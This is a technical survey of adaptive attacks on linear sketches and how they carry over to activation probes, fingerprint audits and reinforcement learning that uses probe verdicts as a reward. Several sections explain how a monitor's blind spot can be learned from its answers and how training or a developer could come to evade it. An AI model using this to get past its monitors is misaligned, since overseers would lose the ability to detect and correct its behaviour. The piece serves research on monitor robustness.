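The first quadratic attacks on sketches were specific to certain designs. One such design is CountSketch, a linear sketch that finds the largest entries of a vector. *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs* (2022) describes an attack on its usual estimator that needs a number of queries about equal to the sketch size, and a more robust estimator that withstands a number quadratic in that size. Cohen and colleagues then found a quadratic attack on both CountSketch and the AMS sketch that works whatever estimator the responder uses, as long as its answers are correct.

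Every input in the attack has one large entry plus random noise. In the sketch, the noise makes the large entry look slightly larger or slightly smaller, depending on the hidden matrix. If each answer reliably revealed the direction of this shift, the attacker would need about k answers. But the shift is only about 1/√k. If the attacker draws the entry's size at random from an interval of fixed width, the shift changes the answer only about once in √k queries, so the answers match its direction only slightly more often than chance.

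The attacker adds up the noise vectors, each with a plus or minus sign set by the answer. The useful part of the sum grows in proportion to the number of queries, while the random part grows with the square root of that number. An advantage smaller by a factor of √k therefore takes k times as many queries to detect, for a total of k².

Ahmadian, Cohen and Stemmer (2025), in *The Cost of Compression*, extended this approach to every matrix and every responder. Their attack draws all its queries in advance from one distribution and uses the answers only at the end, to construct a final vector. It guarantees that either a constant fraction of the answers were wrong, or the final vector defeats the estimator that would have been optimal for the attacker's query distribution. In the second case, the actual responder may be unharmed, because it might be using a different estimator. No attack with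 a single batch of queries could guarantee more, since a responder can reserve an unused block for the final vector.

Experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues show why the size of the signal has to vary. In a simplified version of the attack, the large entry was always 1 and the noise had length close to 1, so every input had length close to √2. This version defeated ordinary estimators. But they point out that a responder that knew the input distribution could have answered √2 every time, which would have been correct for nearly all inputs and revealed nothing about the matrix. The full attack prevents this by drawing signals from both sides of the gap that the responder has to resolve.

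### An attack on a fully informed responder

Cohen and Stemmer removed the either/or in October 2026. The responder in their theorem knows the matrix, the attacker's algorithm and everything that has happened so far. Before each query, it also learns the exact distribution from which the attacker will draw the input. It has unlimited computing power and may change its answering rule every time. Its only restriction is that, until it has answered, it sees the input only through the sketch.

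The theorem holds for every matrix with k rows and more than 40k columns. With probability at least 0.9, the attack produces a round of consecutive queries, all drawn from one distribution, in which the responder gets a large fraction wrong. The number of queries is of the order of

k + α²k² log(2 + α²k).

Each input again combines a signal with noise. One entry, chosen at random at the start, has a value w close to 1, and 40k other entries contain normally distributed noise. The noise has a nearly constant length, so the responder can estimate the length of the input only if it can tell whether w is below 1 or above 1 + α.

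Some noise has the same sketch as the signal. In the four-dimensional example, the sketch has the single row (1, 1, −1, 1) and the first entry carries the signal. One unit of signal, (1, 0, 0, 0), has the sketch 1, and so does the noise vector (0, 1/3, −1/3, 1/3). Their difference therefore lies in the blind spot. If much of the noise points in the direction of this noise vector, even the best possible estimate of w is too uncertain to be useful. At first the attacker doesn't know this direction and spreads the noise evenly over all 40k dimensions. With k = 10,000, each direction then has 1/400,000 of the noise variance. The attacker wants to raise the confusing direction's share to about α², or 1/100, which is enough to hide a gap of width α without making the length of the noise vary noticeably.

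The attack proceeds in rounds, each with a number of queries proportional to k. The attacker knows the true value of w for every query, so it can count the responder's mistakes. If a round contains too many mistakes, the attacker stops and returns that round. If it contains few, the answers must correlate with the noise. The attacker then adds up the signed noise vectors as before and computes a direction from the sum. It updates the noise's covariance matrix by increasing the variance along that direction and rescaling to keep the total variance the same.

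A responder can interfere with the attack by letting its answers depend on parts of the sketch unrelated to w, which may turn the sum well away from the confusing direction. The proof handles this by comparing the current noise distribution with a target distribution that would defeat every responder. The attacker doesn't know the target, but after an accurate round, with probability at least one half, the target has at least 16 times as much variance as the current distribution along the measured direction, so the update moves the current distribution towards the target.

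Cohen and Stemmer track this progress with relative entropy, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. In suitable units, the distance to the target falls by more than 7 after such an update, and no update increases it by more than 2/3. Because the distance can't fall below zero, the number of accurate rounds is at most of the order of α²k log(α²k). Multiplying this by the length of a round gives the bound on queries.

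The attack often stops before it reaches the target, so the returned round shows only that this particular responder made mistakes, which could happen even on an easy distribution. But if the responder stays accurate wherever accuracy is possible, every responder must fail often on the returned distribution, even one that has access to the matrix.

### Why the error rate can approach one half

No attack can force an error rate above one half on yes-or-no questions, because a responder can toss a coin for every answer, which reveals nothing and is wrong at most half the time. Cohen and Stemmer's attack can force any error rate below one half. The difficult case is a responder that gives some wrong answers to hide the information in its correct ones.

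In the attack by Ahmadian and colleagues, the probability of a signal value falls linearly on either side of the gap. The outer half of each slope contains a quarter of that slope's inputs but accounts for half of the correlation between answers and noise. A responder with very precise estimates of w can therefore cancel almost all of the correlation by answering wrongly on the outer halves and correctly elsewhere, which gives an error rate of 25 per cent.

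Cohen and Stemmer let the probability fall off exponentially instead, so that a mistake cancels the same amount of correlation wherever on the slope the responder makes it. To hide everything, the responder now has to be wrong on at least a fraction

(2B − 1)/(4B + 1)

of the queries, where B ≥ 1 determines how slowly the probability falls. This fraction is 0.20 for B = 1, 0.46 for B = 10 and close to one half for large B. Higher error rates cost the attacker more, since a slower fall also weakens the correlation in each answer, but only the constants in the bound increase.

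### Rounding, clipping and adding noise

The bound still applies if the responder rounds the best available prediction, cuts off its extreme values or adds noise to it. Cohen and Stemmer describe a faster attack on all three defences.

For each query distribution, a single number computed from the sketch contains everything the sketch reveals about w. Rounding, clipping and added noise change how the responder reports this number but add no other information from the sketch. Noise at right angles to the hidden direction doesn't affect the number, so it can't correlate with the answers. The attacker's sum therefore points along the hidden direction, apart from sampling error. Each accurate round increases the variance of the best estimate by at least a quarter. About log(α²k) rounds are enough, and the total is on the order of k + α²k² queries, with no logarithmic factor. The same holds if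 the responder refits its predictor to every new query distribution while the projection stays fixed.

Adding noise to the answers slows the attack. Unprotected estimators can fail after about k queries, or 10,000 in the running example. Cohen and Stemmer analyse a responder that is given the mean and covariance of the attacker's noise, computes a linear estimate of w and adds noise with a standard deviation proportional to α. Only the estimate's error depends on the matrix, and its variance is about 1/k. Each answer therefore reveals on the order of 1/(α²k) units of information about the matrix, or 1/100 for k = 10,000 and α = 0.1. For any distribution fixed in advance, a random matrix has at most a 2⁻ᵏ chance of making it hard, so finding a hard one takes on the order of k units of information, or 10,000. At 1/100 of a unit per answer, the attacker needs about 1,000,000 answers.

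This matches the faster attack, so for signal-plus-noise inputs neither side can improve on α²k² by more than a constant factor. The argument holds for accuracies α down to about 1/√k.

### What greater accuracy costs

The attack needs fewer queries when the responder has to be more accurate. The matrix-dependent error stays at about 1/√k as the gap narrows, so it takes up more of the gap and changes the answer more often. In the running example, the error is about 0.01 and the gap is 0.1 wide, so the error affects about one answer in ten. If α shrinks to 0.01, the error is as wide as the gap, and the attack needs only about k queries in a few rounds. For smaller α, the first distribution is enough to defeat the responder.

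The following figures are for k = 10,000, again without constants and logarithms.

| | Formula | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers with a new block each time | α²k | 2,500 | 100 | 1 |
| Safe answers with a private median | α⁴k² | 6,250,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Queries that defeat any responder | k + α²k² | 25,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |

The private median comes within a factor of four of the attack's bound at α = 0.5, and within a factor of 100 at α = 0.1. This gap grows roughly as 1/α² as α shrinks, until α reaches about 1/√k. Until 2026, nobody knew whether better responders or better attacks would close it.

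### Responders with memory

Part of the gap came from a weakness in the methods of adaptive data analysis. To answer Q adaptive questions with error α, the older private methods need a sample of about √Q/α². Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, explain that α enters twice because the noise in each answer must be smaller than α and the standard proof also requires the total privacy parameter to be at most about α. With k rows as the sample, these methods can give about α⁴k² answers.

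A responder can do better if it remembers earlier queries. Cohen and Stemmer use a method by Xin Lyu that learns a weight for each member of the sample as queries arrive. It needs a sample of about √Q/α + 1/α⁴. Applied to sketches, the method can answer α²k² arbitrary adaptive queries, as many as the attack permits, provided that k is at least about 1/α⁴. The example with k = 10,000 and α = 0.1 is exactly at this threshold. Cohen and Stemmer report that the AI model Claude Opus 5.5, when shown Lyu's manuscript, lowered the requirement to 1/α³ in a single attempt. They also note that a sample of √Q/α + 1/α² would settle the question for responders with memory.

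In November 2026, Gribelyuk and colleagues proved that bound, and the proof checker Lean has verified the proof. They also constructed a fixed sketch with about 1/α² rows whose responder uses memory to answer about 1/α² adaptive queries, which again equals the attack's bound. In the running example, 1/α² is 100, so a sketch with 10,000 rows is well past the point where the guarantee of 1,000,000 answers begins.

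The guarantee for a responder with memory holds only if a single copy processes all the queries in sequence. When many servers use the same matrix in parallel, each has only part of the query history. A responder without memory keeps its guarantee even then, because its answer depends only on the current sketch and new random choices.

For responders that have no memory and don't know how the attacker generates the noise, the best guarantee is still α⁴k² queries. Cohen and Stemmer show why the obvious improvements fail. Suppose the responder uses only the number of rows that pass a test, as it does when it adds noise to an average. If 3,400 of 10,000 rows pass, the population share might well be 34 per cent, so an answer far from that would risk being wrong about the population. The responder therefore has to be accurate about both its sample and the population, and meeting both requirements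 for Q questions takes a sample of at least about √Q/α². To do better, a responder without memory would have to use information about which rows pass, exploit some special feature of length estimation, or use a method unrelated to adaptive data analysis. Nobody has found one that succeeds, or an attack that defeats every such responder with only α⁴k² queries.

### Reading the bounds as numbers

The formulas describe how the limits grow with k and α, but they are a poor guide to how many queries will break a particular sketch. In Cohen and Stemmer's proof, the noise occupies 40 × k entries and each round contains at least 48 queries per entry, or at least 1,920 × k queries in total. For k = 10,000 this is 19.2 million, so the attack as written exceeds the 1,000,000 in the table before its first round ends. The constants that determine the number of rounds are larger still, and Cohen and Stemmer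 did not try to optimise any of these constants.

The theorem also requires more than 40 times as many columns as rows, so for vectors with 4096 entries it applies only to sketches with at most 102 rows. Larger sketches are not safe either, since Hardt and Woodruff's theorem covers almost all of them, but the quadratic bound is unproven for these sketches.

The guarantees for responders have large constants too. In the theorem about private algorithms that Hassidim and colleagues use, ε must be below 0.04 to guarantee that most blocks stay accurate, and the theorem then requires at least 1,300 blocks. The sketch in the running example has only 100, so its 10,000 safe answers illustrate how the defence scales, but the proof doesn't cover a sketch of that size.

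Experiments suggest that common estimators are much easier to attack than the proofs imply. Ahmadian and colleagues ran their simplified attack on random projections and AMS sketches with 100, 250 and 1,000 rows, drawing 20 new matrices for each setting. They compared the standard estimators with versions that added noise at three levels. The standard and less noisy versions were more accurate at first, but their errors on the attacker's vector grew faster. At the same noise level, larger sketches resisted the attack for longer. The attack worked even when its noise covered only twice as many entries as the sketch had rows, whereas the proof required on the order of k² entries. It also took fewer queries than the theory guarantees would be enough.

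## When the sketching results apply to a language model

The theorems about adaptive queries involve a vector, a fixed matrix, a responder, and an attacker who sees the responder's answers. Each has a counterpart in a language model with an activation monitor, but some match much more closely than others. Cohen and Stemmer discuss what their result could mean for learned predictors in general, but applying it to activation monitors is mostly inference.

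### Matching the parts

| In the theorem | With a linear probe | With an activation fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Input vector | The activation h | The discrepancy h − h′ between logged and replayed activations |
| Matrix | One row of trained weights | k random rows |
| Responder | A threshold on the score | A threshold on the length of the projected discrepancy |
| Correct answer | Whether the text has the property | Whether the discrepancy is large |
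| Answer | An alarm, a refusal or a reward | Passing or failing an audit |
| Attacker | A user, a training process or a developer | The company running the model |

The matrix is the easiest part to match. Ahmadian and colleagues point out that a compression layer stays fixed across inputs once it belongs to a trained model, and a probe's weights likewise stay fixed between one retraining and the next. Probes with several attention heads fit too, with a larger k. Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, use a probe with eight heads. A head of the usual kind takes two weighted sums of each token's activation, one for how much the token counts and one for what it adds to the score. By this count, eight heads read about 16 numbers per token, and everything the probe computes from those numbers belongs to the responder. (This probe also rescales activations first, so it can detect some changes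 that an unscaled projection would miss.)

The responder in the theorem sees only the sketch until it has answered. Many real monitors don't meet this condition because they also read the text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a defence against jailbreaks that combines linear probes with separate language-model classifiers. The theorem doesn't cover this combination, but it could still apply to a probe alone if someone can observe the probe's verdicts separately.

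In Cohen and Stemmer's model, the responder can be forced into wrong answers even though it sees the whole input as soon as it has answered. A developer who stores all text and replays it later is in a similar position. Replay recovers the full activations, so the developer can find out afterwards which of the monitor's length estimates were wrong, but it doesn't prevent the errors at the time of the query.

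The theorem's assumption about the attacker is harder to meet. Attackers must know every entry of the vectors they submit, because they use those entries to work out which noise the answers correlate with. Users of a hosted model don't have this knowledge, since they write text and never see the activations it produces. Anyone with the model's weights can compute the activations, and a training process computes them anyway.

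### Who receives the answers

In ordinary use, a model's weights don't change, and the monitor's score goes into the developer's records rather than back to the model. Since the model's computation doesn't depend on the score, its activations don't adapt to the monitor's matrix. If that matrix is a random projection drawn independently of the model and its inputs, the guarantee for inputs fixed in advance applies, and it covers a number of activations exponential in k. A trained probe has no such guarantee, because its weights are learned from labelled examples rather than drawn at random, but the activations don't adapt to its errors either. AI agents are a partial exception. If a monitor blocks an agent's action and the agent reads the error message, its next action may depend on the block.

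When a monitor triggers refusals, users can see its decisions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares classifiers set to refuse 0.1 per cent of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. At that rate, learning whether a conversation was refused provides about 0.011 bits on average, compared with a maximum of one bit when both outcomes are equally likely. Ordinary users therefore learn very little about the monitor. Someone who keeps rewording a request that the monitor sometimes refuses learns more per attempt, but in that case the person is adapting rather than the model.

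Training can pass back far more answers. Parekh and Goyal trained a probe to recognise when a reasoning model pads its reasoning after reaching an answer. To stop the padding, they used the probe as a filter in reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with high rewards more likely. The model writes eight solutions to each problem. A correct solution earns a reward of 1 if its average probe score is below a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Each update depends on how a solution's reward compares with the average of the eight.

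Suppose all eight solutions to a problem are correct and the probe flags two of them. Without the filter, all eight would earn the same reward and the update would be zero. With the filter, the average reward is 0.75, so the six unflagged solutions become more likely, and the update depends entirely on the probe's verdicts. The model never receives a score, as Parekh and Goyal note, but the scores still change its weights. For one set of school mathematics problems, training made three passes through 7,440 problems with eight solutions per problem on each pass, so the probe gave 178,560 verdicts.

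No part of this process needs to represent the probe or aim to evade it. One of Woodruff and Zhou's examples of unintentional adaptivity is an optimisation procedure that calls the same randomised subroutine at every step. Reinforcement learning with a fixed probe has this structure. The training process adapts to the probe, even if the developers only wanted shorter reasoning.

How much training can exploit a probe depends on which model's activations the probe reads. In Parekh and Goyal's design, a frozen copy of the original model reads each solution, and the probe reads that copy's activations. Training can change what the model writes, but not the activations the probe receives for a given text. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach when it rewards a model with probe scores for correcting its own factual errors. If the probe read the activations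 of the model in training, its score for the same text could gradually change.

In Parekh and Goyal's experiment, the probe kept working despite the feedback. They relabelled solutions to programming problems from before, during and after training without using the probe, and its scores still separated padded from unpadded solutions perfectly. The result comes from one training run on one kind of task, but it shows that returning a large number of verdicts is not enough by itself to make a monitor fail.

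Some training methods would give the model more information than the monitor's verdicts. A developer could add the score w·h to the training loss and compute its gradient. The derivative of w·h with respect to h is w, so the first update would already use the probe's weights. The model would then correspond to a white-box adversary, to which the query bounds do not apply.

Developers also use monitors to choose among finished models. A post on the AI Alignment Forum, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, argues that this is much safer than training against the monitor. It supposes that 10 per cent of training attempts produce an aligned model, one that pursues the goals its developers intended, and that a test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones. In 100 attempts, 9 of the 10 aligned models pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned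 ones. A developer who discards failures and tries again until a model passes ends up with an aligned model half the time, after 5.6 attempts on average.

Training against the test may not make a model any more likely to be aligned. In the example, every misaligned model that fails the test has a neighbour with slightly different weights that is also misaligned but passes. Training would then probably just move the model to that neighbour, leaving the chance of alignment at about 10 per cent. This is the post's intuition about how training behaves, whereas the 50 per cent figure follows from the assumptions by Bayes' rule.

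The sketching results suggest a reason for the difference. Models produced without regard to the test are like vectors fixed before the matrix is drawn. The chance that any of them fools the monitor is at most the sum of their separate chances, and choosing among them can't raise it. Training instead combines many verdicts to build a new model that wasn't on a fixed list, as the attacks do when they add up noise vectors according to the answers.

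In practice the line between validation and training is less sharp. The post concedes that developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, which makes later candidates adaptive, and that they can overfit to a validation test, although this is much less of a problem than with a training objective. It also says that selection depends on a good test and a reasonable supply of aligned models. If 1 per cent of attempts produce an aligned model, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2 per cent chance of being aligned. The reply *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* questions the distinction itself, because ordinary training objectives already correlate with alignment to some degree.

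Selection by score can also happen after training. Prasad and colleagues have their model write up to 32 candidate corrections and use the one their probes score highest. No training uses these scores, but the chosen candidate is more likely than the others to have a score that is too high.

### How freely activations can vary

The attacker in Cohen and Stemmer's theorem sets 40k + 1 entries of each vector to any values and the rest to zero. For k = 2, 8 and 32, the fingerprint sizes that Karvonen and colleagues tested, the attacker needs 81, 321 and 1,281 entries. All three sizes are below the theorem's limit of 102 rows for activations with 4,096 entries.

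Users of a language model can't do anything like this. Even for k = 2, they would need texts whose activations vary independently in 81 entries and are zero in the other 4,015. The activations also have to contain whatever the model needs to produce its output. Getting an activation past the monitor doesn't help a user with a harmful request if the model can no longer fulfil it.

A remark in the same paper shows that such restrictions can make an attack fail completely. Suppose any k columns of A are linearly independent, as they almost always are when the entries of A are normally distributed. If every input is zero outside the same k known entries, the responder can solve for those entries exactly. It then reports the exact length no matter how many such inputs an attacker submits, and the attacker learns nothing about A from its answers.

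The same reasoning applies to activations that lie in any r-dimensional subspace. Let the columns of U be an orthonormal basis for the subspace. Every activation in it has the form h = Uc, where c has r entries and the same norm as h. Its sketch is Ah = (AU)c, so for these activations the 4096-column matrix A acts like the r-column matrix AU. The theorems hold for every matrix of a suitable shape, so they apply to AU with r in place of d. For k = 32, this gives the following ranges.

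| Dimensions the activations occupy | Consequence for a random sketch with 32 rows |
|---|---|
| Up to 32 | A responder that knows the subspace recovers every activation exactly |
| 33 to 531 | A blind spot exists within the subspace, but neither general theorem applies |
| 532 to 1,280 | Hardt and Woodruff's attack succeeds with polynomially many queries |
| 1,281 or more | Cohen and Stemmer's attack succeeds with roughly k² queries |

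The last two rows still assume an attacker who can submit any vector in the subspace. Which row describes a given model depends on how many dimensions its activations occupy at the monitored layer, which has to be measured.

Even if the number turned out to be small, a monitor could rely on it only if the developer knew the subspace and the activations stayed close to it. The developer would have to estimate the subspace from examples, and further training could move the activations out of it. Real activations would also lie near a subspace rather than exactly in it. The part outside adds an error to the recovered vector, and this error can be large if AU shrinks one of the r directions almost to zero.

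Extra rows in the sketch can partly check whether activations stay in the subspace. If r = 20 and k = 32, the sketches of activations inside the subspace fill only 20 of the 32 dimensions. Values in the other 12 should be almost zero, so a large value there indicates that an activation has left the subspace. But these 12 values are a linear sketch of the part outside the subspace, so there are at least 4064 dimensions in which an activation can leave without changing them.

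The relevant dimension for a fingerprint is that of the discrepancy h − h′, which may be much larger than that of the activations. Two computers running the same model round their results differently, which probably changes most entries of h slightly. A replaced or altered model could also differ from the original in directions along which the original's activations hardly vary.

A fixed model can produce only as many different activations as there are texts, but this limit helps only when the texts are short. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000ᴸ texts of L tokens. To cover all of them at once, the failure probability δ for each must be below the reciprocal of that number. Keeping the error in the squared length within 50 per cent then takes roughly 184 rows per token of text, by the formula 4ε⁻² ln(1/δ). For texts of more than about 22 tokens, this exceeds 4096 rows, which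 leaves no compression.

So restrictions on activations don't restore a general guarantee for the monitor, but they do mean that an attack is no longer guaranteed to succeed. To get harmful output without raising an alarm, an attacker needs a text whose activations both support that output and look ordinary in the sketch. The blind spot is large enough to leave plenty of room for activations that look ordinary, but none of the theorems shows that one text can meet both requirements for a particular model and monitor, or how many attempts it would take to find one.

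### Estimating a length and recognising a property

A fingerprint check is an instance of the problem the theorems are about. In the method of Karvonen and colleagues, the company running the model sends its fingerprints to a verifier, who computes the length of the projected discrepancy, ‖A(h − h′)‖, for each token. The verifier averages these lengths over a batch and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. The threshold allows for the discrepancies seen between trusted runs on different hardware.

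This is essentially the gap-norm task. Every error of the kind the theorems force is therefore an error that the verifier would care about.

In this design, however, the number of queries doesn't matter, because the company is a white-box adversary from the start. It needs the matrix to compute its fingerprints, so both parties generate the matrix from a shared random seed. Karvonen and colleagues rely on cost instead of secrecy. A company that secretly runs a cheaper, degraded model can produce valid fingerprints only by running the correct model as well, which uses up the savings. This deters a company that is trying to save money, but it gives less protection against one that has another motive for altering the model and might be willing to pay for both.

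The quadratic bound would become relevant if the matrix were secret and the company learned the verdicts. A company that adjusts its software after each failed audit would then be submitting adaptive queries, even if it was only trying to fix a fault.

A linear probe, by contrast, computes its score w·h exactly for every activation, including those an attacker has chosen with full knowledge of w. If the probe is wrong, it is because w·h doesn't track the property the developer cares about.

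The single row (1, 1, −1, 1) used earlier gives the activation (3, 1, 2, 0) a score of 2. Adding (1, −1, 0, 0) changes the activation to (4, 0, 2, 0) but leaves the score at 2. If the property is present whenever the score is at least 1, the probe is right about both activations. If the property depends on whether the second entry is positive, the probe must be wrong about one of them, because their scores are the same. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so whether the probe makes an error depends on how the property relates to the score.

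Every direction in the kernel contributes equally to length, so one theorem can cover all matrices. No theorem that general can exist for classification, because some properties depend only on w·h, and for those a single number is enough to answer any number of adaptive queries correctly. Other properties also depend on the kernel part. For these, some pairs of activations give the same probe output although only one of the two has the property. How easily anyone can find such a pair depends on the property and the model.

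The quadratic bound counts the answers needed to force errors in a length estimate. A probe doesn't estimate lengths, and a single row couldn't do so to within 10 per cent even for inputs fixed in advance. Setting k = 1 in the bound therefore doesn't show that a probe fails after a handful of queries. Experiments on probes are needed to find out how long a probe keeps working against people or training processes that adapt to it.

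The two problems share a mechanism. Cohen and Stemmer observe that their attacks and black-box attacks on learned models both try many small changes to an input, weight each change by the answer it produced, and average the results. The average points in a direction that affects the answers. Ahmadian and colleagues see the same pattern in attacks on image classifiers, where small changes to the pixels cause a wrong label. These classifiers are highly non-linear overall but have large linear components, especially in the early layers. Ahmadian and colleagues ask whether these components could partly explain the classifiers' vulnerability.

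They also argue that attacks on a single estimator matter in machine learning. The vector their attack produces may defeat only the best estimator for the attacker's query distribution. But training tends to bring a model close to the best estimator for its training data, at least locally, and the model then implements only that estimator. A monitor trained on data resembling the queries would probably have the same weakness.

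### Refitting a predictor over a fixed projection

Developers can respond to failures by retraining the monitor. If they retrain only the part after the projection, the setup resembles the closest case to neural networks in Cohen and Stemmer's theory. In that case, a fixed layer compresses its input linearly, and the developer keeps refitting the predictor built on it to whatever inputs are currently arriving. They give the example of LoRA, a common technique that adapts a network by training small added matrices while leaving the original weights unchanged. The comparison holds when the added matrices come after the compression.

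A small case shows what refitting can and can't do. Suppose the projection has the rows (1, 1, −1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, 1), the first entry of each input carries a signal w, and the others carry noise u₂, u₃ and u₄. The two measurements are

y₁ = w + u₂ − u₃ + u₄ and y₂ = w − u₂ + u₃ + u₄.

At first the noise is small everywhere, and a predictor that reads only y₁ does well. An attacker then increases the noise in the second entry, and the predictor starts to make mistakes. Refitting it to use the average of y₁ and y₂ fixes this, because u₂ and u₃ cancel, leaving w + u₄, and u₄ is still small. The attacker then moves the noise to the fourth entry. Both measurements contain the sum w + u₄, and no function of y₁ and y₂ can separate the two terms, because the projection discards the difference between the first and fourth entries. Refitting the predictor again can't recover that difference.

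In the full attack, the attacker doesn't know where this confusion lies and learns it from the predictor's accurate answers. The faster of Cohen and Stemmer's two attacks works even if the developer refits the predictor to every new distribution. If the predictor stays accurate for as long as accuracy is possible, the attack ends with inputs on which every predictor using that projection often fails. The developer would then have to change the projection, because retraining on those failures wouldn't help.

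The setting of this result differs from that of a language model monitor in several ways. The attacker chooses the inputs to the compression directly, with normally distributed noise, while a monitor's projection receives activations that the model computes from text. The quantity to predict is one entry of the input or the length of the whole input, whereas a monitor predicts a property such as harmful intent. The projection is also arbitrary, but developers often train a monitor's projection to keep the information relevant to a particular property. The result supports the narrower inference that if the property depends on information the projection discards, retraining the later layers can't restore that information, and accurate verdicts may help someone find inputs where the loss matters.

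Even in the idealised setting, it is not known whether the faster attack, which needs far fewer rounds of queries than the general one, works against learned predictors. The faster attack assumes that answers depend on the sketch only through the best estimate of w, plus fresh randomness. A network trained on a finite number of examples will be slightly worse than the best predictor, and its mistakes may depend on other parts of the sketch. Such mistakes would add correlations in other directions and could obscure the useful one. Cohen and Stemmer ask how close to the best predictor a trained one must be before these correlations are small enough for the faster attack to work. The answer wouldn't make a fixed projection safe, because their general attack already covers learned predictors of any quality.

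## Activation probes: what they read and where they fail

A linear probe computes its score w·h exactly, but it can still be wrong if the activation doesn't contain the property or contains it in a direction that w doesn't pick up. It can also be wrong if it reads the wrong tokens or its threshold is badly placed. Researchers can often tell these cases apart by training a second probe on the kind of text where the first one failed. If the second probe succeeds, the activations contained the information and the first probe missed it.

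### From labelled text to an alarm

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, describe the standard recipe, which they applied to a version of ChatGPT-4o. The developer starts with labelled text, such as passages that experts have marked as violent or not violent. The model processes each passage, and the developer saves its activations at one layer. A logistic regression then learns to predict the label from the activation. It computes

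p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

and p is the estimated probability that the text has the property. Fitting means choosing w and b so that p is close to 1 for the positive examples and close to 0 for the negative ones, usually with a penalty on large weights.

With the activation h = (3, 1, 2, 0) and weights w = (1, 1, −1, 1) used earlier, the score w·h is 2. If b = −1, the probe's estimate is σ(1), or about 0.73. If the text has the property, the estimate is 0.27 too low, so a training step adds a small multiple of 0.27h to w. If the text doesn't have it, the estimate is 0.73 too high, so the step subtracts a small multiple of 0.73h.

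If the probe's weight vector w starts at zero, it remains a sum of multiples of the training activations throughout training. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on 450 prompts. In a model with 4096-dimensional activations, those prompts span at most 450 dimensions, and the probe gives no weight to any direction at right angles to all of them. A linear probe can nearly always separate 450 points in 4096 dimensions perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect score on the training data is therefore weak evidence that the probe detects the intended property, and developers have to test it on other text.

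Researchers often set the alarm threshold at the value of p that 1 per cent of harmless texts exceed, which gives a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The detection rate is the share of harmful texts that exceed the same threshold. Researchers also report the AUROC (or AUC), which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

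### Combining many tokens

A probe can score a whole text by averaging its scores over all tokens, taking the highest score, or using only the last token. The best choice depends on the task. Tillman and Mossing found that averaging activations, after scaling each to the same length, did much worse than using the last one. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite, with the last token consistently doing badly and the average among the best options. Its task was to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm, where the evidence is often spread over the whole conversation.

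An attention probe learns which tokens to rely on. Each head has two weight vectors, q for how much a token counts and v for what it adds to the score, and computes

f = Σⱼ aⱼ (v·hⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q·hᵢ).

The weights aⱼ always add up to 1. A probe with several heads adds their results.

A multi-layer probe passes each activation through a small neural network before scoring it, so it can detect combinations that no weighted sum can separate, such as a property that holds when exactly one of two features is present. Kramár and colleagues use a network with two layers of width 100 in front of their attention probes. The first layer takes 100 weighted sums of each activation, so for d = 4096 the blind spot still has at least 3,996 dimensions.

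Tillman and Mossing also trained a sparse autoencoder and fitted probes to its features. This network rewrites each activation as a few active features from a dictionary of about 512,000. These probes outperformed probes on the raw activations, although Tillman and Mossing note that other groups have found little or no benefit in many settings.

### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues compared a probe with a language model that reads the same text. They had GPT-4o write a training set of high-stakes and low-stakes messages in varied tones, styles and languages. The first versions relied too heavily on telltale words, so the researchers generated the situations separately from the messages and removed examples that a simple word count could classify. The probes read layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers.

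The test data came from six existing datasets, including medical records, conversations about mental health and dialogues in which a model uses software tools. None of this text came from the generator that produced the training data. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, comparable to that of language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The largest monitors that worked from a written instruction did better.

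The gap was clearer at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, where the best probe detected 43 per cent of the high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor detected 55 per cent. If a service handled a million conversations, 100 of them high-stakes, the probe would find 43 of those and raise about 10,000 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probe shouldn't make decisions affecting users by itself, but could serve as a first filter for a monitor that uses more compute.

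The probe's advantage is that it needs far less computation than a separate monitor model. By one estimate, an attention probe uses about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 16 billion for a monitor with 8 billion parameters and 140 billion for one with 70 billion. The probe's total is about a millionth of the smaller monitor's, not counting the activations, which the monitored model computes anyway.

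The test data were also somewhat easier than real traffic, because McKenzie and colleagues labelled them with GPT-4o and discarded the cases it classed as ambiguous. A deployed monitor would have to judge those cases too. Human annotators largely agreed with the remaining labels, but the probe may still have learned to detect what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes.

Hand-written examples showed some of what the probe had learned. It gave a high score to a message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit, and a low score when the word "emergency" was removed. In another, the word "jammer" had a high value under v, but q gave most of the weight to "research" and "purposes". This weighting suppressed information that was present in the activations, so the probe classified the message as low-stakes.

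Training on examples from the intended setting helps with this kind of error. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the same source as a test dataset noticeably improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed the best language-model monitor. That comparison favours the probes, because McKenzie and colleagues didn't give the language-model monitors the same extra training.

### Long prompts in Gemini

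Kramár and colleagues faced stricter requirements because they were preparing probes for a product. Their probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Legitimate security work uses much the same vocabulary, and real attacks are rare. So when choosing a threshold, they gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks and 25 times the weight of false alarms on legitimate security questions.

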